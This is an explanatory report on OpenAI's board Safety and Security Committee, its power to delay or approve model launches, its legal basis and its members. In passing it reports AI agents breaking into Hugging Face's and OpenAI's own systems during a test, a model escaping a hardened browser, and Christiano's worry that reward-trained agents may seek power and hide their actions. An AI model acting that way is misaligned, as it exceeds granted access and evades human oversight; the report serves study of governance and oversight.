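# Board safety committees with power to delay frontier AI model launches

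## What a board safety committee does in a model launch

A board safety committee is a small group of a company's directors who oversee how the company tests its AI models for dangerous abilities and decides to release them. A few developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have such a committee or something close to it. The clearest case is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On paper, the SSC can hold back a new model that managers want to ship.

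### Boards, directors and committees

A corporation's managers, led by the chief executive, work there full time. They hire staff, set budgets, build products and choose launch dates. The board of directors oversees them. It often has around ten members, most of whom have other jobs, and it meets only several times a year. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions, but it does not run the company day to day. Directors learn much of what they know about the company from its managers.

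A manager can also be a director, and chief executives often sit on their own companies' boards. An independent director is not an employee or manager of the company. Stricter definitions also exclude people with business ties to it.

Boards hand detailed work to committees of a few directors. Most large companies, for example, have an audit committee, which goes through the accounts more closely than the full board could. Some committees study a question and make a recommendation to the board, while others can decide on the board's behalf. A safety committee needs this second kind of authority to delay a model launch itself.

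The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Foundation and the company have separate boards. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board, and the Foundation says the committee's remit is safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company.

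### One launch, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the order of events before a launch. It is the company's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. A risk counts as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy tracks whether a model could lead to such harm by helping with biological and chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, or automating AI research. OpenAI defines two thresholds for each of these abilities. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and needs safeguards before release. The Critical threshold is for models that open up a new route, which need safeguards even during development.

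**Technical teams test the model.** They run a set of automated tests on every covered model, using a version that almost never refuses a request, at its most powerful settings, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, OpenAI picks in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can follow up with "deep dives", which may involve laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weak points.

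OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In separate sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

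Who does this testing inside OpenAI is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

**The Safety Advisory Group recommends.** The test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI managers from different parts of the company. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deep dive if it cannot tell. If the model has crossed one, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. Astra's launch plan included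 a narrower release, in which only a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

**OpenAI's leadership makes the go/no-go decision** and accepts any remaining risk. Appendix B of the framework defines "leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, and the SAG cannot block or "filibuster" the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Up to this point, everyone with a formal role in the launch is the chief executive or works under the chief executive.

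The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has an oversight role and is the first body in the chain that does not answer to the chief executive. Under Appendix B, it has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from leadership. The appendix gives the full board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. No step requires a launch to wait for the committee, so a decision takes effect whether or not the committee reviews it.

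The committee checks whether the managers' process was sound and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence presented to it. It does not repeat the tests. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, described the committee's job as "overseeing risk management at OpenAI".

Outsiders can't easily see how this works in practice. OpenAI published a good deal about Astra's tests and safeguards and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release, but *Path to Astra* mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. Readers can follow the technical argument for release without learning who weighed it or whether anyone on the board had doubts.

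### Later changes to the chain

The decision chain in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework was still in place a year later. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union, and that document refers readers back to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. At board level, the newer document adds that OpenAI will present material updates of it to the SSC and that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes. Announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

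In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026, with early evidence that Astra might be such a model, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. It described new monitoring and security measures at length, but no change to who makes the decision. The April 2025 decision chain is therefore the one to work from, though anyone copying it should first check whether the revision has appeared.

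The reason for the revision also matters for board committees. OpenAI built its chain around launches, but some of its hardest safety decisions in the summer of 2026 came well before a launch. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A committee with power only over releases would have no formal say in whether training is paused or continued.

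### Advising, delaying and approving

What a committee can do when it disagrees with management comes in roughly three grades.

- With the power to **advise**, the committee gives its opinion to the managers or the full board, and they decide.
- With the power to **delay**, the committee can stop a release for a time, usually until management has dealt with particular concerns. If the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead.
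- With the power to **approve**, the committee has to consent before any release. If it does nothing, the model stays where it is.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Monday. Its testers have found that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the managers' advisory group considers the safeguards good enough, and the chief executive has approved the release. On the Thursday before, the four members of the board's safety committee learn that an outside tester bypassed those safeguards in an afternoon. Management promises a fix within a month but still wants to release the model on Monday. Assume that the committee acts by majority vote and that the full board does not intervene.

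| Power of the committee | All four members want to wait | The members split two against two, or cannot meet in time |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | It recommends waiting. The model ships on Monday unless the chief executive has a change of mind. | The model ships on Monday. |
| Delay | It orders a hold. The model waits for the fix. | The model ships on Monday. |
| Approve | It withholds consent. The model waits for the fix. | The model waits until three members agree to release it. |

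When the committee is united, the power to delay a launch and the power to approve one lead to the same result. The results differ when the committee is divided, slow or badly informed, as a group of part-time directors must fairly often be. A committee that can only delay has to learn of the problem, meet and agree before the launch date, so managers who brief it late get to launch by default. If the launch needs the committee's consent, a late briefing puts the launch date at risk, which gives managers a reason to brief the committee early.

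The strength of a power to delay also depends on who decides when the delay ends. If the committee judges whether management has met its concerns, and there is no time limit, the power is close to a veto. If management makes that judgment, the committee may be able to delay a launch by only a few days.

Approval is not obviously the better design, however. Developers now release models often, and directors who must sign off on every one may end up signing things they have barely read. A developer can limit this by requiring consent only for models above a risk threshold, but then whoever decides which models are above it has considerable power. At OpenAI, when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, the SAG decides.

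The board in Appendix B can reverse a decision that leadership has already made. This power does not fit neatly into any of the three grades. The board can use it as a veto before the launch, but reversing the decision after the launch means withdrawing a product that people are already using.

### Where OpenAI's committee stands

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. On September 16, 2024, it became an independent committee under a new chair, Zico Kolter, and Altman left it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). In October 2025, OpenAI completed its move to its present structure under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026.

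At first, OpenAI's committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024, the company gave the committee, "along with the full board", oversight of launches, including authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). This wording does not make clear whether the committee can use that authority alone.

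Later descriptions of the committee's power disagree. Kolter spoke of being able to "request delays" in an interview that Fortune (2025) published, and he thought the 2025 agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) went further and credited it with "final authority" over releases. A request is weaker than an order to wait, which is weaker than a right of consent, so these descriptions cannot all be accurate. OpenAI's 2024 announcement supports only a power to delay, perhaps shared with the full board. The 2025 legal texts are a better guide than any of these summaries.

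A postponed launch can be a formal delay, which the board committee itself requests or orders, or a management hold, which executives or staff decide on, whether or not the committee is involved. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the company cited its researchers' concerns and its head of safety systems explained the decision. That looks like a management hold, so it shouldn't be counted as proof that the committee works.

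### Questions for anyone setting up or judging a committee

1. What can the committee do, and to which models? Does its power reach training and internal use, and can the full board overrule it?
2. Who sits on it, and do they know enough about AI to disagree with the people who brief them?
3. What do the members see before a launch, who prepares it, and how many days do they have to read it?
4. What would make the committee delay a launch, who decides that the delay is over, and has it ever happened?
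5. How much influence does the chief executive have over the members' seats, their information and their staff?
6. How have other frontier developers arranged board review, and does any of them give the board a stronger hand?
7. Who outside the company can find out whether the committee did its job, and what can they do if it did not?

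## Defining the committee's powers and what they cover

A committee can hold back a model only if some document gives it that power. The type of document determines who can take the power away and who can go to court if managers ignore it. The wording determines which decisions that power covers. OpenAI's committee gets its authority from several documents. The public ones give it strong powers over releases, but OpenAI has not published the two that define its authority in detail.

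### Where the power can come from

| Source of power | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The board, with another vote | The board, by instructing or dismissing managers |
| Certificate of incorporation or bylaws | For the certificate, the directors and usually the shareholders; for the bylaws, often the directors alone | Directors, and shareholders in court |
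| Contract between a parent organization and the company | Both sides together | Either side, in court |
| Agreement with a regulator | The company and the regulator together | The regulator, in court |

A board resolution is the easiest way to give a safety committee its powers, and also the easiest to undo. Directors can later weaken the committee, even during a dispute over a launch. The certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state, is harder to change. Lawyers also call it the charter, so it can be confused with a committee's own written rules, which are also called a charter, and with the OpenAI Charter, a statement of that company's principles.

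A contract is weaker when the same people run both sides, because they can amend it together or decide not to sue. A company cannot undo an agreement with a regulator by itself, but the agreement is of little use unless the regulator learns of a breach and is willing to act. An internal policy such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is weaker than either, because the company can usually rewrite it without asking anyone outside.

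A developer can base a safety committee's authority on several sources at once. OpenAI's committee gets its authority from a September 2024 board resolution, a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, a contract between the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and agreements with two attorneys general.

### From recommendations to a power to delay

OpenAI's May 2024 committee could only advise the full board, and had no recourse if the board rejected its recommendations. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security processes. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee took its recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI adopted them after the board's own review.

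On September 15, 2024, OpenAI's board signed a unanimous written consent, which is a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting. The next day, OpenAI published a summary of the new arrangement, including the committee's authority to delay a release "along with the full board". The committee's legal powers come from the consent, which OpenAI has not published. The later agreement with California quotes one line from it, which puts the committee in charge of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls, in both the development and the deployment of models. That scope is broad, but the power to oversee and review does not necessarily include the power to stop anything, so the power to delay must come from another part of the consent.

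In the September announcement, OpenAI also said it planned a single safety framework with clear criteria for launching a model, which the committee would approve. A committee that approves the criteria influences every launch, including those it never reviews. It also has less need to intervene at the last minute, since managers know the standard in advance.

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives the committee a smaller role. Under it, OpenAI's leadership makes release decisions, the full board can reverse them, and the committee has only "oversight." Someone who read only this policy would conclude that the committee cannot reverse a release decision itself.

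### The restructuring agreements

The two attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because their offices supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity. OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Both offices negotiated changes and then allowed the restructuring on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, contains California's conditions. Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the statement's main terms. The two sets of conditions largely match.

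Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The memorandum expressly excludes "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to decisions by the committee's members.

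The duty limits the reasons a director may act on, but it does not itself favor delay. Suppose holding back a model for a month would cost the company a billion dollars in sales. A director may not consider the lost sales, but may consider the patients the model could help during that month, or the chance that customers will switch to a rival's less carefully developed model. Two directors can therefore follow the rule and vote in opposite ways. A director's reasons are also hard to prove. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) urged the attorneys general to require records, made at the time of each important decision, showing that the committee considered only the mission.

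The Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also held a warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee's judgment about releases. On its face, the ban on considering shareholders' financial interests covers the Foundation's shares too. A director could argue that the Foundation's interests should count because it spends its money on the mission, and the memorandum does not address that argument.

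The duty is at least hard to remove, because it is in Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which the company can amend only with the Foundation's prior written approval.

Under paragraph 9 of the memorandum, the Foundation and OpenAI Group were to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions related to safety and security. Taken at face value, this wording gives the committee a power to approve, which is the strongest power a committee can have.

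The rest of the sentence makes that reading less certain. The right is to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so its strength depends on what the committee was doing before October 2025. If managers had been waiting for the committee's consent before each major launch, the contract made that practice an obligation. If the committee had only been able to object, an "effective" approval right may mean only that managers have to respect its objections. Only the contract can settle which reading is correct. The word "approval" fits the first, but OpenAI's public description of the earlier practice as a power to delay fits the second better.

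Under paragraph 11, the committee can require "mitigation measures", "up to and including halting the release" of a model or AI system, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Delaware's terms include the same power, and the Delaware Department of Justice called the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security.

Paragraph 11 is firmer than the September 2024 announcement. It lets the committee "require" a measure, does not mention acting along with the full board, and sets no time limit. The point about thresholds matters because OpenAI's managers choose the tests and judge the results. A committee that could intervene only after a failed test would depend on them to declare the failure. Under paragraph 11, the members can order a halt because they do not trust the test.

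The memorandum says the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority. That supports committee chair Zico Kolter's view that the agreements mostly confirmed existing powers. However, the agreements did change who can enforce those powers.

The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can also remove them, so it can act against a company board that defies the committee. However, this power belongs to the Foundation's whole board, so the committee's members would have to persuade their fellow directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board.

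OpenAI's page emphasizes that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time". Not For Private Gain reports that the certificate also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%, for a total of 74%. About nine-tenths of those shares would have to vote for a removal that the Foundation opposed, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement. Such a removal is unlikely but possible, and a director who expects to vote against a profitable launch might bear it in mind.

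The Foundation controls the company board only as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N. The memorandum does not place this condition on the committee's power to halt a release.

#### Changing and enforcing the agreements

Neither side can end the California memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. This protects the committee if the company changes its mind, but two features of the memorandum weaken that protection.

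The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. The memorandum does not specify how many days' notice the Foundation must give for these changes, whereas it must give 21 days' written notice of a change of control or a change to the company's mission. If the Foundation's board cut back the committee's powers after giving notice, the attorney general could still argue that this broke the promise that the committee would "continue to have" them, and a court would have to decide.

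The other weakness is that the memorandum is between the attorney general and the Foundation. OpenAI Group, which builds and releases the models, is not a party in its own right. The contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is meant to fill this gap by binding the company directly, so it may be the most important document in the arrangement.

### The missing documents

Neither the contract nor the board consent is public, though the California attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and of any material amendment. The public therefore doesn't know whether the committee can act without the full board, how many of its members have to agree, which company actions need its approval, or whether silence counts as a refusal. Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contractual right, "including whether it remains in place".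 The group has asked OpenAI to publish both texts.

A new Preparedness Framework could answer some of these questions without disclosing the contract. The April 2025 version predates the restructuring and, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, does not distinguish between the Foundation and the company or mention the committee's power to require mitigations or stop a release. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices for training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers incidents and safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but has no section on who makes the decisions. OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December 2026.

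A prospectus might also clarify the committee's powers. A company that offers shares to the public has to tell investors who controls it, and it would be hard to leave out a board committee that can stop the company's main product from going on sale. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain described an OpenAI share offering as only a reported plan, for 2027 or sooner, and asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the offering. If OpenAI has since filed a public prospectus, that is the first place to look.

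Until one of these documents appears, the California memorandum is the best public guide to the committee's powers. Where the Preparedness Framework gives the committee less power, the memorandum should prevail, because a company's own policy cannot override its agreement with a state.

### When the committee says stop and management says go

Suppose the developer in the earlier example is OpenAI. Days before a Monday launch, it learns that an outside tester has bypassed its biological-weapons safeguards. On Friday, all four members of the committee vote to halt the release until the fix is ready. The chief executive replies that the model will ship on Monday anyway.

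| Text | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 announcement by OpenAI | The committee, "along with the full board", can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. | Can the committee act alone? Who decides that the concerns are addressed? |
| Preparedness Framework | Leadership decides. The committee can review the decision and demand information, and the full board can reverse it. | Can the committee itself stop a release? |
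| Agreements with California and Delaware | The committee can require mitigations, including a halt. | How does it vote? Can the Foundation's full board overrule it? |
| OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation | The company's directors may consider only the mission. | Do they have to follow the committee's decision? |
| Board consent and contract | Unpublished, apart from the line quoted in the California memorandum. | Possibly all of the questions above. |

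Under the public texts, the committee should prevail over the chief executive. Paragraph 11 allows a halt even though the model passed OpenAI's own tests. For the reason already given, it matters little that the Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to leadership. The chief executive could cite the phrase "along with the full board" to argue that the committee's four members cannot act alone, but that phrase comes from a summary published a year before the memorandum, and the memorandum mentions only the committee.

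An appeal to the Foundation's full board would be more likely to succeed. A board that creates a committee by resolution can normally give it new instructions or new members by another resolution. The memorandum does not forbid the full board from overruling a particular halt. The Foundation would have to notify the attorney general of a material change to the committee's authority, but its lawyers could argue that overruling one decision does not change that authority. The directors would still owe loyalty to the mission, and the attorneys general could challenge them on that ground. Even so, the committee seems more vulnerable to its parent board than to the company's managers.

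If management released the model in open defiance, the Foundation could sue OpenAI Group under the contract. It could also replace the company's directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive. The California attorney general could go to court in San Francisco. Each of these would take at least days, while a launch takes minutes, so millions of people might be using the model by the time a judge heard the case.

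A developer can make it harder for managers to ignore the committee by requiring launch staff to get written clearance from the committee's secretary before they give outsiders access to a covered model. Managers who wanted to ignore the committee would then have to order their staff to break a written rule, which is harder than letting a planned launch proceed. None of the public texts provides for such a step at OpenAI.

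A chief executive is probably less likely to defy the committee openly than to dispute whether the problem has been solved. The chief executive may, for example, report that engineers have patched the safeguard. The September 2024 announcement does not specify who judges whether that is enough. Neither does the memorandum, but a power to "require" a measure would mean little if managers could certify their own compliance. A new committee's rules should state that a halt ends only when the committee votes to end it.

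### What counts as a release, or as a safety matter

The committee's powers apply only to matters within its remit, which OpenAI's texts describe in several ways. In September 2024, the company promised the committee briefings on "major model releases" and oversight of "model launches", but defined neither term. A release might be major because the model has a new name, or because it can do something dangerous that earlier models could not. The two don't always coincide, since a company can give a modest upgrade a new number and release a large one as a routine update. If managers decide which releases are major, they also control which launches the committee hears about in time to act.

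The phrase "safety and security" is just as open to interpretation. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it reads the phrase. In the memorandum's mission-only duty, the phrase includes everything the committee's members do in that role, so the committee can widen the duty by taking up a new subject. The approval right covers company actions relating to safety and security "as described above", which refers to an earlier description of safety processes and practices. This could mean that the company needs approval only when it changes those processes, for example by dropping a test, or that it needs approval for any action that affects safety, including each launch. The broader reading fits better with a committee that can halt a release, but the company's lawyers could defend the narrower one.

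The definition matters for updates to released models, which are frequent and can make a model more capable or less guarded than the version the committee reviewed. The memorandum's phrase "release of models" could well include a new version, but the word "major" in the 2024 announcement could exclude it. Most updates are too minor for directors to review, but ten small ones can add up to a large change. A rule could address this by requiring the developer to compare each version with the last one the committee reviewed, rather than with the version before it.

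It is also unclear whether the committee can have a model withdrawn after release. OpenAI promised to send the committee reports on monitoring after launch, so it should learn of problems. The committee's power to require mitigations has no stated end date and might cover a withdrawal, but the memorandum's example is halting a release.

**New products on existing models** can raise the risk even if the model doesn't change. A model that answers questions about chemistry becomes more dangerous if a new product lets it order materials and run laboratory equipment. The memorandum covers "AI systems" as well as models, which helps the committee in such cases. Similarly, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes its rules for reporting to EU regulators, OpenAI undertook to update a model's safety report, as appropriate, if new uses or integrations materially increase the risk.

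Limited previews are harder to classify. A preview for a few hundred testers gives outsiders access, and someone could steal a tester's account. If the committee reviews only the general release, it acts after outsiders already have access and customers have begun to expect the model. But requiring a full review for every preview would discourage a cautious way of releasing models. The committee could instead review the whole release plan once, before the preview, and set conditions for each later expansion.

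**Government contracts** may not involve a release. A defense ministry might buy access to a model that the public already uses, but with some safeguards removed. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and the public record contains no answer. Signing such a contract would count as a company action relating to safety and security if the approval right is read broadly, but would fall outside a power that covers only new models.

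### Harm before launch

A committee that can only stop launches cannot control what happens to a model before launch. Outsiders can steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers can use to run it. Employees can use an unreleased model to work on the company's own code, where its mistakes or sabotage may go unnoticed. A model can also cause damage during a test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's agents did so in the summer of 2026, when they compromised part of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

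Halting a release would not have prevented any of this. It can even prolong the exposure, because the model stays inside the company, where staff may use it with fewer safeguards than the public version would have.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already requires safeguards for Critical models during development, before any launch. Astra was the first such model. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra and was tightening its security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and had paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter requirements. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation several weeks later, when Astra had still not been released.

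I doubt a careful lawyer would be confident, from the public texts, about whether the committee could have ordered such a pause itself. The argument that it could relies on the word "development" in the description of the committee's oversight and on the broad term "mitigation measures", which would ordinarily include stopping a dangerous training run. But if the phrase "up to and including halting the release" marks the upper limit of the committee's power, an order to stop training may exceed it, because stopping training can cost far more than a late launch.

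Concentrating on launches still makes sense because a launch has a date and requires a clear yes-or-no decision. Training involves many small decisions every day, and part-time directors could not approve them all. Instead of approving each one, a committee can choose a few checkpoints, such as the start of the largest training runs, the first internal use of a model above a risk threshold, and the restart of work after a serious incident. At those points, it could review the safety documentation that OpenAI now wants developers to have before they continue a frontier training run.

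### The Frontier Governance Framework

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 does not extend the committee's reach in this way. It covers some risks that the Preparedness Framework does not track, such as large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and it sets a lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

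The committee appears once in the document, in the rules for amending it. Several senior managers and the SAG can propose changes, and OpenAI's legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents "material updates" to the committee "for oversight". The document does not define "material" or require the committee's approval. This role is much smaller than the one OpenAI announced in September 2024, which included approving the company's integrated safety framework.

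For individual models, the document requires a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development and internal use, though the sentence does not identify who approves it.

Not For Private Gain called the new document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, while OpenAI presents it as an addition that deals with specific regulations. OpenAI's description is more accurate about the committee's powers, because nothing in the document limits the committee's power to halt a release under the agreements with the attorneys general. But California's AI safety law can penalize the company for breaching the document, so if the document does not require OpenAI to consult the committee about a particular model, the law gives it no added reason to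 do so.

### Writing the scope of a new committee

A developer starting afresh can avoid most of these disputes by listing the events that require a review, instead of relying on words like "major". The following list would cover the cases above:

- the start or restart of a training run above a stated size, or after a serious incident
- the first internal use of a model that has reached, or may have reached, a risk threshold
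- the first access for anyone outside the company, including testers
- an update or new product that materially raises the risk since the committee's last review
- a contract that removes safeguards or allows a use that the company otherwise prohibits

The committee also needs the right to call in any decision not on the list, because managers will sometimes misjudge whether an event qualifies. It can keep its workload reasonable by letting managers handle routine cases and report them afterwards. The board should adopt the list and the committee's voting rules together, publish both, and put them in a document that neither management nor a bare majority of the board can change in the week of a launch.

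## Choosing the committee's members

A committee's powers matter only if enough of its members are able and willing to use them. Members must understand the evidence well enough to question it and be independent enough of the company to act on their doubts. Such people are hard to find because most people who understand frontier models have worked for, or do business with, the companies that build them.

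OpenAI's committee, the SSC, appears to have five members, assuming the four from September 2024 have all stayed. The outside interests in the table come from company announcements and from a list of directors' commercial ties that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026, shortly before Paul Christiano joined.

| Member | Joined the committee | Background | Known outside interests | On OpenAI Group's board? |
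|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | In 2024, held posts at Bosch and at Gray Swan, an AI security startup | No, observer only |
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | None on the list | Yes |
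| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired US Army general who led the National Security Agency | None on the list | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI alignment researcher and former OpenAI employee | Heads a research nonprofit; has had a US government post | No, observer only |

### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, four of its members were directors: chief executive Sam Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the full board. The remaining five were OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, including Altman, who was the boss of the other five. The announcement did not specify whether the employees could vote.

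The committee's insiders knew the models better than any outside director could, and a chief executive who has helped decide to delay a launch is less likely to fight the delay. But the insiders would have been reviewing their own work. The head of preparedness would have helped judge tests that the preparedness team had run, and Altman would have helped review launches that he or his deputies had approved.

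Nakasone joined in June and Kolter in August. OpenAI (2024) still listed Altman, Taylor and unnamed technical experts as members when it announced Kolter's appointment. Five weeks later, Altman was no longer a member. Morris wrote that the company had "seemingly" removed him to address concerns about conflicts of interest. Taylor also left the committee, though he continued to chair the full board. Morris gave no reason for his departure, but Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and that would have been a good reason by itself.

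The new committee consisted of Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. None of them worked for OpenAI, which fixed the most obvious problem with the first committee. The change also removed five technical experts and left Kolter as the only AI researcher for the next two years.

### Technical and general expertise

A technical member can tell when a reassuring test result means little. Kolter, for example, developed early methods for building AI models with guaranteed resistance to certain attacks, and in 2023 his team showed that software could automatically find ways around the safeguards of large language models. If managers report that testers failed to break a new model's safeguards, Kolter can ask which attacks the testers tried and name others they should have tried.

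A committee made up only of AI researchers would have its own gaps in expertise. Nakasone knows how foreign governments steal secrets, which matters for protecting a model's weights. Seligman can tell a binding commitment from a vague assurance, which is useful because the committee's authority depends on legal agreements. Members from outside the field also force managers to explain themselves in plain language. If an intelligent lawyer can't follow the argument that a model is safe, the argument may be flawed.

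A committee with only one technical expert is fragile, because the other members will tend to defer to that person and nobody else can catch the expert's mistakes. A second expert helps most if the two have different specialties. For example, Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while much of Kolter's work is on how well models withstand attacks.

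A developer can check for gaps by comparing the members' expertise with the risks it tracks. At OpenAI, Nakasone and Kolter know about cyberattacks, and Christiano has written about the automation of AI research. None of the committee's five members has a public record of work on biological or chemical weapons. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, an oncologist, is on the Foundation's board but not on the committee. Outside advisers could fill this gap, but they would not have a vote.

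### Christiano's appointment

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation said he had been "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

Christiano is hard to reassure about AI risk. In his statement on joining the board, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He thought AI systems might soon do AI research by themselves, which could make them far more capable within months. He also worried that training AI agents to get as much reward as possible could lead them to seek power and hide what they had done. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not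 on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano's estimates were higher by November 2026. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, reported a figure of about 20% from a lecture earlier that month, but it covered a wider range of outcomes, including collateral damage. The September and November figures for takeover or loss of control are closer to comparable, though Christiano had cautioned that his numbers express a subjective belief and might not be stable. He attributed his changed view to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month and to new findings from the evaluator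 METR on the pace of progress.

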